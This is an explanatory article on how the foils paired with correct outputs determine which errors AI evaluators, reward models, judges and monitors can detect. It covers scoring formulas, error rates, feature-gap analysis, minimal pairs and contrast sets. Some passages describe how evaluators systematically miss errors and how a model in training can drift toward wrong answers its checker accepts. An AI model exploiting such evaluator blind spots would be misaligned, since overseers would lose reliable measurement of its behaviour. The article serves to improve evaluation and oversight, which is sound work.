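# How the choice of foils determines which errors an AI evaluator can detect

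## What a foil is and how an AI evaluator uses one

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects outputs, most often those of another AI system. Developers rely on evaluators because people cannot read everything a language model writes. Developers train and test evaluators largely by pairing an acceptable output with a foil, which is an alternative that is usually wrong or worse, and seeing whether the evaluator can tell the two apart.

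Suppose a developer uses a language model as an evaluator, prompting it to pick the better of two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. One answer is a short, correct paragraph giving the year 1869, and the other is a recipe for lentil soup. The model picks the paragraph. The developer then replaces the recipe with an equally fluent paragraph about the canal that gives the year as 1896, and the model picks the wrong answer about half the time. Only the wrong answer differs between the two trials. The model can pass the first trial just by recognizing the topic, but it has to know the date to pass the second.

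The Suez case is made up, but real evaluators have shown this kind of unevenness. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers planted errors of known types in answers and had language models grade them out of 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from that year, scored 87 of the 91 answers with a planted coherence error below 8, but only 52 of the 83 with a planted error in copying a number. A wrong number may well deserve a smaller deduction than jumbled text, so the high grades were not necessarily all mistakes, but three of the wrong-number answers got full marks.

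### The word "foil"

Philosophers of explanation use "foil" for the alternative, Q, in a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than another country that also had a drought. To explain that, one might cite the Indian government's failure to store food. Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference, roughly something in the history of P with no counterpart in the history of Q, so which causes qualify depends on Q.

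Lipton also points out that P and Q can both be true. For example, one can ask why Jane rather than Frank won a prize even if the committee sometimes awards two. This is harder to allow in evaluator tests. If the supposed wrong answer is acceptable, the foil is mislabelled and the test item is broken.

Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, argues that knowledge has the same structure, so that nobody simply knows that P, only that P rather than Q. Schaffer's character Mikey can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi, so he knows that his drink is Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it is Coke rather than Pepsi. Similarly, a detective who has found Mary's fingerprints but never checked what is missing knows that Mary rather than Peter stole the bicycle, but not that Mary stole the bicycle rather than the wagon. Philosophers dispute whether "know" always involves an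 implicit Q, but this doesn't matter for testing an evaluator, because the Q in a test is explicit and someone had to choose it.

In machine learning, "foil" became the name of a dataset. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, took photographs with human-written captions and replaced one noun per caption with a related but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". A system had to classify each caption as correct or foil. The two visual question-answering models in the study recognized about 92% of the correct captions but detected only about 35% of the foils. A majority vote of three people detected 94.5% of the foils.

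The 35% is an average over very different foils. One of the models caught every caption in which "glove" had replaced "racket" and none in which "airplane" had replaced "motorcycle". It caught 95% of the swaps from "giraffe" to "sheep" and under 1% of those from "zebra" to "giraffe". Both models are long obsolete, but a tester who had used only the glove-for-racket captions would have concluded that this one caught every foil.

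### Reward models, judges, critics and monitors

When developers use an evaluator to train, check or monitor another AI system, it is an oversight model.

A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers usually fit it to pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. Older, scalar reward models output only the score or a preference. Generative reward models first write out criteria or a critique, then state which response is better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one of these in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

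A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade one output or to compare several. A generative reward model is similar, and the distinction depends mostly on how the developer uses the verdict. The order in which candidates appear can sway a comparison. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each response in its own prompt. Some judges also get a reference answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult exam questions, each with a response to grade and the verified answer, and the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. Grading with the verified answer is closer to matching than to finding a mistake, so this figure is poor evidence of how accurate the same judges would be without it.

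A critic looks for specific errors and describes them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a language model as a critic because certifying a whole solution as correct is a stronger claim than pointing out one error in it. However, such a model can also report errors in valid solutions.

A monitor watches another AI system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It normally judges a single record with no alternative to compare it with, so its foils are the examples of bad behaviour that its developers contrasted with ordinary behaviour when they trained it or chose its alarm threshold.

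### Why only the difference in scores matters

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula from the statistics of tournaments. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

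P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by exp(a) gives the second, which depends only on a − b. Scores of 2 and 0 give A a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 102 and 100. A single score therefore can't be read as a probability of being correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting calibrated confidence from a reward model requires a further step to convert the scores.

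Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels when they are compared. If both responses in every pair are polite, and the model gives each one point for politeness, training cannot show whether it should have given ten points or minus ten. The model can therefore learn from a dataset only about features that vary within its pairs.

The other consequence is that a foil contributes little to training once the model easily rejects it. Training minimises −log P for the preferred response, and the gradient with respect to the gap between a pair's two scores has magnitude 1 − P. This is 0.5 at a gap of zero and about 0.007 at a gap of five, some 75 times smaller. Once a reward model scores the lentil soup five points below the canal paragraph, thousands more recipes will hardly change the model, and none of them contains any information about dates.

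### Training pairs, test items and live comparisons

Foils appear in an evaluator's training, testing and use, and different people may choose them each time. The work by Chen and colleagues includes all three. They collected about 109,000 preference pairs from four existing datasets for training. For the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, they kept only pairs that the partly trained model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, which removed foils that were already easy and those that were still too hard. They tested the model on the pairs in two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. In use, the finished model compares whatever two responses it receives, criterion by criterion.

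The scores that the team lists for other evaluators show how much the test items matter. On the Chat part of RewardBench, JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B gets 96.6% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 95.8%. On the Chat-Hard part, where guessing would give 50%, JudgeLRM gets 60.5% and Skywork gets 91.4%. The order reverses on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where JudgeLRM gets 86.4% and Skywork gets 54.7%. A reader could not have predicted either result from the Chat scores alone. The prompts differ between these tests as well as the foils, so the foils may not account for the whole gap.

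The comparison made at the moment of judging is the easiest to forget because nobody designs it. If a judge compares two drafts from the same weak model, the better draft may still be bad. A judge that scores a single response has no foil, so its standard comes from its training and any examples in its prompt. In either case, a test result applies to real use only to the extent that the alternatives in use resemble those in the test.

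### Missed errors and false rejections

An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs can accept a wrong one (a missed error) or reject an acceptable one (a false rejection). The percentages in the table are for one of the caption models that Shekhar and colleagues tested.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is acceptable** | Correct acceptance (92.0%) | False rejection (8.0%) |
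| **Output is wrong** | Missed error (65.5%) | Correct rejection (34.5%) |

Half the captions in that test were foils, so overall accuracy was 63%, low enough to raise suspicion. When fewer outputs are wrong, overall accuracy can hide the same weakness. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

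Newer judges do not all lean towards acceptance. On 124 items where nearly all of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were all false rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all missed errors, possibly because another Gemini model had written the responses. The balance also depended on the prompt. Over all items, missed errors made up 81% of mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy barely changed. The correct labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, which weakens the accuracy figure more than the contrast between judges.

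The two rates also distort any score a judge gives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the case of a judge that misses 30% of errors and falsely rejects 10% of good answers. With this judge, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The judge overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for those above 75%.

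In training, a false rejection penalises the model for a good answer and a missed error rewards it for a bad one. If the errors were random within each row of the table, the harm would be limited. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the training signal would be multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, and it would keep its direction as long as that number stayed positive. But *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), drawing on earlier work, describes real verifier errors as systematic, and says that their pattern, not their overall rate, determines whether training stalls or collapses. A model in training can drift towards the wrong answers that its evaluator accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when the reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the data available during such training are in general not enough to detect the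 accepted errors, so someone has to audit correctness from outside.

The term "false negative" has several meanings in this literature. In work on verifiers, including *Checking the Checkers*, it means a correct answer that the verifier rejects (a false rejection). In work on search engines, it means a fault in the data. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) uses it for a passage that is relevant to a query but treated as irrelevant in the training set, which makes it a mislabelled foil. An evaluator that accepts such a foil is correct but will be scored as wrong. People who build alarms tend to count an error as the "positive", so for them a false negative is a missed error.

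### What a pass establishes

When an evaluator passes a test item, it shows only that it distinguished the correct output from that item's foils. It might still accept other wrong outputs, just as someone who can tell Coke from Sprite might not be able to tell Coke from Pepsi. It may also have relied on a difference other than the one the tester had in mind.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the expert annotators took to mean characters. The annotators preferred response B, partly because response A exceeded the limit and never named the product. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, including the length and the missing name, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji and a heading that described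 the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but did not check their length. Across the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less well than o3's did.

A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so this comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. A more direct test would use a foil with the same emoji and heading but slogans that run to 140 characters.

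## Deciding which errors the foils must reveal

Before collecting foils, a developer has to decide how they will differ from acceptable outputs. A small calculation shows what can go wrong when the developer leaves out some of these differences.

### A worked example with three features

The evaluator in this example is an illustration, far simpler than any real one. It scores each response as

w1 × correctness + w2 × length + w3 × harmlessness

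and the tester does not know the three weights. Each test item pairs an acceptable response with a foil. A difference of (1, 1, 0) means that the acceptable response is one unit more correct, one unit longer and equally harmless. The evaluator passes the item if it scores the acceptable response higher, which happens when w1 × 1 + w2 × 1 + w3 × 0 is more than zero.

Suppose every pair differs by (1, 1, 0). An evaluator then passes whenever w1 + w2 > 0, so one that scores only length, with weights (0, 1, 0), gets 100%. Adding ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would only repeat the same inequality.

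The tester now adds pairs that differ by (1, −1, 0), in which the foil is wrong but longer. To pass them, an evaluator needs w1 − w2 > 0, so the length evaluator fails them all. Together with the earlier condition, this means that w1 must exceed the absolute value of w2. Neither condition involves w3, so an evaluator with weights (1, 0, −10), which strongly prefers harmful responses, still gets 100%.

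Pairs that differ by (0, 0, 1) would expose it, since they require w3 > 0, but they would not show whether the evaluator gives harm enough weight. An evaluator with weights of (1, 0, 0.1) would pass all three kinds of pair and still prefer accurate instructions for making a poison to a refusal. To rule this out, the tester needs pairs in which the features conflict, such as (−1, 0, 1), where the acceptable response is a refusal and the foil contains more correct information. The evaluator passes these pairs only if w3 > w1.

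| Evaluator and its weights | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only length (0, 1, 0) | passes | fails | ties | ties |
| Rewards harm (1, 0, −10) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Barely penalises harm (1, 0, 0.1) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Puts harmlessness first (1, 0.5, 2) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

### The general result

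If w is the list of weights and d is a pair's list of differences, the evaluator passes the pair when w·d, the sum of each weight times its difference, is positive. A feature shared by both members of a pair cancels out of the score gap in a test, just as it does when a reward model is trained. Combinations of features can cancel too. If some combination v never varies within any pair, then v·d = 0 for every pair, and adding any multiple of v to the weights changes none of the score gaps. A pass therefore constrains the weights only along the differences present in the pairs.

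*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) used the same inequalities to design short tests of whether a robot shares a person's values. Each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the robot passes if its weights lie on the right side of every cut. Some comparisons are redundant. In the worked example, any evaluator that passes the pairs that differ by (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) must also pass a pair that differs by (2, 0, 0), because (2, 0, 0) is their sum. After removing redundant comparisons, the researchers needed two to check any robot in a small grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the other that it preferred ordinary squares to water. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six of the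 100 comparisons they had collected. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

The guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester and the robot share, which Brown and colleagues call their biggest assumption. They point out that the features can be complicated and learned by a neural network, with the weights in its last layer. But someone testing a language model evaluator rarely knows its features, and "correctness" is unlikely to be one of them. The caption model that always caught some noun swaps and never caught others clearly had no single weight for wrong nouns. So for real evaluators, the result is best read as a limit on what a test can show. Even when the pairs vary a feature, they test the evaluator's preference about it only in the kinds of cases they include.

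A tester who can put numbers on the features can check for gaps before running any evaluator. The tester multiplies each pair's list of feature differences by itself to form a square matrix, averages the matrices, and finds the smallest eigenvalue of the average. It is zero exactly when some weighted combination of the features never differs within a pair. For equal numbers of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) pairs, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0, and the zero corresponds to harmlessness. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), a paper on inferring people's preferences from their choices, uses a condition of this kind and notes that it does not depend on the unknown weights.

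The weights that the training pairs leave open in a reward model are probably set by the language model from which training started. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference pairs with identical settings. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third starting model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The experiment varied the source and number of pairs but not how much the answers in each pair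 differed in these values, so a lack of such differences may not be the whole reason the gap persisted.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Few developers have a list of the features that vary within their pairs, let alone numbers for each feature. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for recovering such a list from an existing dataset. It distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which concern features that vary between the two responses in a pair, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response the annotators chose. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are religious, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer secular or religious responses. Measurable preferences depend only on how the responses were produced, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels.

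The method runs in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, although nobody can read it directly.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to compress each list of differences into 32 numbers, of which only about four are not zero, and to rebuild the original list from them. With so few numbers available per pair, each of the 32 tends to settle on one recurring difference, such as the use of emoji. Its sign shows which response has more of the feature.
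3. A language model reads five pairs in which a given number is large and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the autoencoder's numbers.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

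The first three steps find the measurable preferences, and the fourth finds the expressed ones.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments. They scored predictions of the annotators' choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned for the purpose averaged 0.766. They report that the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the full embeddings could achieve.

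That is a lot for about four numbers per pair, but the list of features doesn't cover everything that varies. In the conference version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that an autoencoder with 128 numbers found 72 distinct features in Community Alignment, while the standard one with 32 found 24. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers from all seven datasets, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. So a developer can use the method to check whether the pairs vary in tone, topic or willingness to answer, but not whether they contain any wrong dates.

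### One instruction, two sets of differences

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed their annotators to start conversations about values with a language model, but they obtained the competing responses differently. PRISM drew them independently from 21 language models at a high temperature, which makes each word choice more random. Community Alignment mostly used a single model and prompted it to write several responses at once that represented diverse values.

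PRISM's 21 models gave more variety than a single model would in some respects. Their responses varied in style, in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question at all. On abortion or religion, one response might give substantive information while another declined to. PRISM could therefore measure how annotators reacted to these differences. Refusing to express any opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9.

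Community Alignment's responses were fairly uniform in style but varied in content. Some gave concrete steps and others gave advice about mindset, some were optimistic and others critical, and only some brought up social justice or the environment. Annotators favoured concrete steps by 17 points and disfavoured off-the-beaten-path recommendations by 7. A developer would have learned more from Community Alignment about which advice people prefer, but more from PRISM about how they feel about refusals.

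The two projects also recruited different people in different countries, so Movva and colleagues say only that the sampling method is the likely cause. A controlled experiment in the Community Alignment paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), makes that explanation more convincing. The experiment compared three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts: PRISM's originals from 21 models, independent samples from one Llama model, and responses from the same Llama model when asked for four that "represent diverse values". In each set, a GPT-4o judge labelled which response better expressed a chosen type of value, such as traditional or secular. The researchers then trained models on each set to favour that type of value.

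The fine-tuned models beat the original model about as often as chance would predict with either set of independent samples, but around 70–90% of the time with the deliberately diverse set. The prompts, judge and training methods were the same, so the improvement came from the candidates. A separate count on everyday questions helps to explain it. Four independent samples included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% after the request for diversity.

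Even at 60%, many prompts lack the difference in question. Asking for diverse values produced variety in values, so a developer worried about factual errors would presumably have to ask for factual errors.

### What the labels add

The features in the fourth step correlate with annotators' choices, but Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any feature caused those choices. They add that a model can learn a feature either way. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts where it came up. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of it. To show whether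 annotators disliked sustainability itself or only irrelevant mentions of it, the dataset would need prompts where sustainability matters, with pairs in which only one response addresses it.

A dataset can also contain the right difference with the wrong label. On LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request put a response at a 31-point disadvantage, and in many of these pairs the refusal was appropriate and the other answer was unsafe. A reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the difference most strongly raised its score to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. In the terms of the worked example, voters had marked the harmful response as the winner in plenty of (0, 0, 1) pairs, which pushes w3 below zero.

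### Choosing comparisons by optimal design

Once a developer has more candidate pairs than annotators can label, the next decision is how many of each kind to use. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, chooses measurements so that the resulting estimates are as precise as possible. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply it to questions with several candidate answers. They represent each answer by a list of features and compute the differences between the answers to each question. They then choose the share of labels, π(i), to spend on each question i so as to maximise the determinant of

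V = Σ π(i) Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ

where the columns of Aᵢ are the differences for question i. They prove that these shares also minimise the largest value, over all questions, of a measure of how uncertain the predictions are.

In the worked example, let p, q and r be the shares of pairs that differ by (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The determinant is 4pqr, which is zero if any kind of pair is missing and largest when each kind makes up a third. Random selection does badly when one kind is rare. If only one question in 2,000 involves some feature, random selection gives that feature about one label in 2,000, however important it is.

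In tests on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets, the method ranked answers as well as the next-best method with less than a third as many labels (150 against 500 in one case, 300 against 1,000 in the other). The researchers simulated the feedback from a model in which preferences were a weighted sum of the features, so the reduction in labels might be smaller with real annotators.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) judge a selection of pairs by the quality of the language model trained on them. The best selection depends on the parameters that the labels are supposed to estimate, so they use the starting model's parameters instead. In simulations, this did almost as well as the ideal selection. Pairing the answers that the starting model was most likely to give did poorly, so a model's most typical outputs don't necessarily make the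 most informative comparisons. Their method also beat arbitrary selection when they trained two small, older language models, GPT-2-large and Pythia-2.8B.

All these methods require the features to be known in advance. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) explicitly assumes that the user's reward is linear in known features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. A missing feature does more damage than a rough approximation because nothing in the calculation reveals it. If the tester in the worked example forgets harmlessness, the determinant for the two remaining features is 4pq, which is largest when the pairs are split evenly between the first two kinds. The design looks optimal despite the omission. Using embeddings as the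 features avoids naming them, but the design will then spread the pairs over whatever the embeddings encode, which may not include correctness.

Selection also cannot create a difference that no candidate pair contains. Han and colleagues have to assume that the candidates for each prompt are varied enough, because if they are near-duplicates, some parameters cannot be learned however many comparisons people label. Optimal design is therefore useful for dividing a labelling budget among known differences, but someone still has to decide which differences to include.

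### From feared errors to required differences

The steps below combine these results into a procedure. The running example, a judge that grades answers to questions about medicines, is made up.

1. Rewrite each feared error as a comparison that a bad evaluator would get wrong. "The judge misses dosage errors" becomes "the judge prefers an answer that says 500 mg to an otherwise identical one that correctly says 50 mg". If nobody can write the comparison, the fear is still too vague to test.

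2. Look for features that nobody thought to fear. A language model can help here. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had one write reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, all before anyone had labelled a choice. For chatbot responses, the 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between options, so such a list is a supplement to expert knowledge and records of past failures. Much of the other 94% may be unimportant, but the calculation can't tell which part.

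3. List the features that tend to accompany a good answer, such as length, a confident tone or citations. For each one, plan some pairs in which the acceptable answer has more of it and some in which the foil does. The benchmark RM-Bench treats writing style in this way. Without both kinds, the judge can pass by using the feature as a substitute for checking the dose.

4. Decide what should happen when two requirements conflict. An answer might give the right dose but omit a dangerous interaction, while another gives the warning and is vague about the dose. If pharmacists agree on which is better, that comparison tests whether the judge's priorities are right. If they don't, it has no correct verdict and shouldn't count towards a pass.

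5. Put the planned pairs in a table with one row for each kind of pair and one column for each feature, and mark the acceptable answer as higher, lower or equal on each. A column in which every entry is "equal" is untested. Then write down some bad evaluators, such as one that always prefers the longer answer or one that checks doses but ignores interactions, and work out how each would do. If one of them passes every row, add a row that it fails.

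6. Ask for the required differences explicitly when producing the responses, because independent samples may rarely contain them. Before paying for labels, confirm on a sample of the pairs that the intended difference is there.

7. Set a minimum number of pairs and a separate pass mark for each row, since overall accuracy can hide complete failure on a rare kind of pair.

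## Editing correct examples into wrong ones: minimal pairs and contrast sets

The most direct way to give a pair the required difference is to change one thing in an acceptable example. Linguists have long done this with what they call minimal pairs. For example, "bat" and "pat" differ only in their first sound but have different meanings, which shows that English speakers treat "b" and "p" as different sounds. People who test language models have borrowed both the method and the name.

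### Minimal pairs of sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to English grammar. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and the foil "The cats annoys Tim". The benchmark has 67 kinds of pair and 1,000 pairs of each kind. For each kind, linguists wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

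The evaluator here is the language model itself. Its score for a sentence is the sentence's probability, which it computes by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The test doesn't require training the model to judge grammar, so a pass can't come from such training.

The program sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. They had twenty people judge five pairs of each kind. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals chose it 88.6% of the time. The researchers dropped two further kinds of pair on which the majority disagreed with them too often. GPT-2, the best of the four models they tested, scored 81.5%.

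Some of the pairs test whether a model can tell when a sentence needs "that" and when it needs a word like "what". In a made-up example of the first type, "She knew that he found the keys" is right and "She knew what he found the keys" is wrong. In one of the second type, "She knew what he found" is right and "She knew that he found" is wrong. All the models more or less succeeded on the first type and failed on the second. A model that just preferred "that" would get the same results, so a tester who had built only the first type would have concluded wrongly that the models had learned the rule.

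Whether an evaluator detects an error also depends on the unedited part of the sentence. GPT-2 usually detected the wrong verb in sentences like "The sisters bakes", but it scored 22 points lower on the same edit when a singular noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bakes". Templates tend to supply few such contexts, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety.

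### Checking that the edit makes the sentence wrong

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 101 languages and about 128,000 pairs in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. They started from real sentences in Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. A program found a subject and its verb, looked up another form of the verb, and swapped it in, turning "The boy walks" into "The boy walk". All the pairs concern agreement between the subject and a verb or participle in number, person or gender.

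Editing correct examples into wrong ones can easily produce mislabelled foils. In Turkish, a plural subject can take either a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. A program that changes the plural verb to a singular one produces another correct sentence.

To catch such cases, Jumelet and colleagues counted how often subjects and verbs agree in the annotated sentences. When the subject comes first, plural subjects take plural verbs 99% of the time in Dutch but only 16% of the time in Turkish. The researchers discarded the pairs for any type of agreement whose rate was significantly below 90% and kept the rest, including those with too little data to tell. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement had a rate significantly above 90%, so the scores for those languages should be trusted less.

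Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, two openly available models, did best overall, averaging 90.2% each. Some of the remaining errors came from the way language models split text into pieces, which are often shorter than a word. Models were more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the correct one took more pieces. A pair that looks minimal to its writer can therefore also differ in the number of pieces the model processes.

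### What a loosely matched pair measures

Some linguists object to using probability as a measure of grammar at all. Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was very improbable when he wrote it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) work out when comparing the probabilities of strings is a legitimate test of grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

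They suppose that a writer first chooses a message m, which includes both an idea and a way of phrasing it, and then usually puts it into words correctly but occasionally makes an error. The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over all the messages that could have led to it, with and without an error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. If errors are rare, one message dominates the sum. For a grammatical sentence s that expresses m, log P(s) is roughly log P(m). For an ungrammatical sentence s′ that looks like a failed attempt at m′, it is roughly log P(m′) − c, where c is the cost of the error. The difference between the two is therefore

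log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) − log P(m′) + c

If the messages match, the first two terms cancel, leaving only c, so the comparison measures how strongly the model penalises the error. The same cancellation removes shared features from a reward model's score gap.

If the correct sentence and its foil express different messages, the result depends on which message is more common. Suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. If the foil's message is 10,000 times more common than the correct sentence's, the foil is still ten times more probable, and the model fails the pair even though it correctly penalises the error. If the foil's message is much rarer, even a model with no knowledge of grammar passes.

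Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". A model might prefer the second because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". They also found that GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon. Published test sets contain much looser pairs. One test set they used matches a sentence about bruised apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

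They tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using the distance between the two sentences' embeddings to estimate how well their messages matched. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and less strongly when the messages matched less well. The models' preferences also correlated with people's ratings of the sentences. In English, this correlation was weaker for pairs that matched less well, but a small Chinese dataset showed no clear pattern, possibly because its pairs varied less in how well they matched or because the Chinese embeddings were worse.

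The theory also explains why a fixed score threshold is poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Critics of minimal pairs have argued that a model that knew grammar would score every grammatical sentence above every ungrammatical one, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from several test sets and found that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% of matched pairs right. The researchers reply that the overlap is expected, because a sentence's score also includes the probability of its message.

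Both sides could be right, since they describe different uses of the score. An evaluator's accuracy on matched pairs does not carry over to accepting or rejecting single outputs. Comparing the scores of a matched pair cancels the effect of whatever its members share, such as the difficulty of the topic, but that effect remains when a single score is compared with a threshold. A developer who plans to use a threshold should also test the evaluator on unpaired outputs.

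Most judges give a verdict in words, so the tester never sees these probabilities. Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates its grammatical knowledge, because the result also depends on how well it interprets the question. Jumelet and colleagues, however, cite more recent work in which larger models did better when asked than when scored by probability. Matching is necessary either way, because if a judge is shown a correct answer about a rare disease and a wrong answer about a common one, its choice may depend on which disease is more familiar.

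### Contrast sets and the local decision boundary

A minimal pair tests one difference at a time. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed making several slightly edited versions of each item in an existing test.

Ordinary test sets usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they have the same gaps. Contrast sets were designed to fix this weakness. In SNLI, a widely used dataset, a model must decide whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in its entailment examples, in either the training or the test data. A model can learn to rule out entailment whenever "cat" appears, and doing so will improve its test score.

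A decision boundary separates inputs that should get different labels. Gardner and colleagues define the local boundary around a test item x as the set of all inputs x′ less than a small distance ε from x, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is any sample from that neighbourhood, usually of inputs whose correct label differs from x's. Since nobody has a good formula for the distance between two texts, the researchers let experts decide what counts as a small change.

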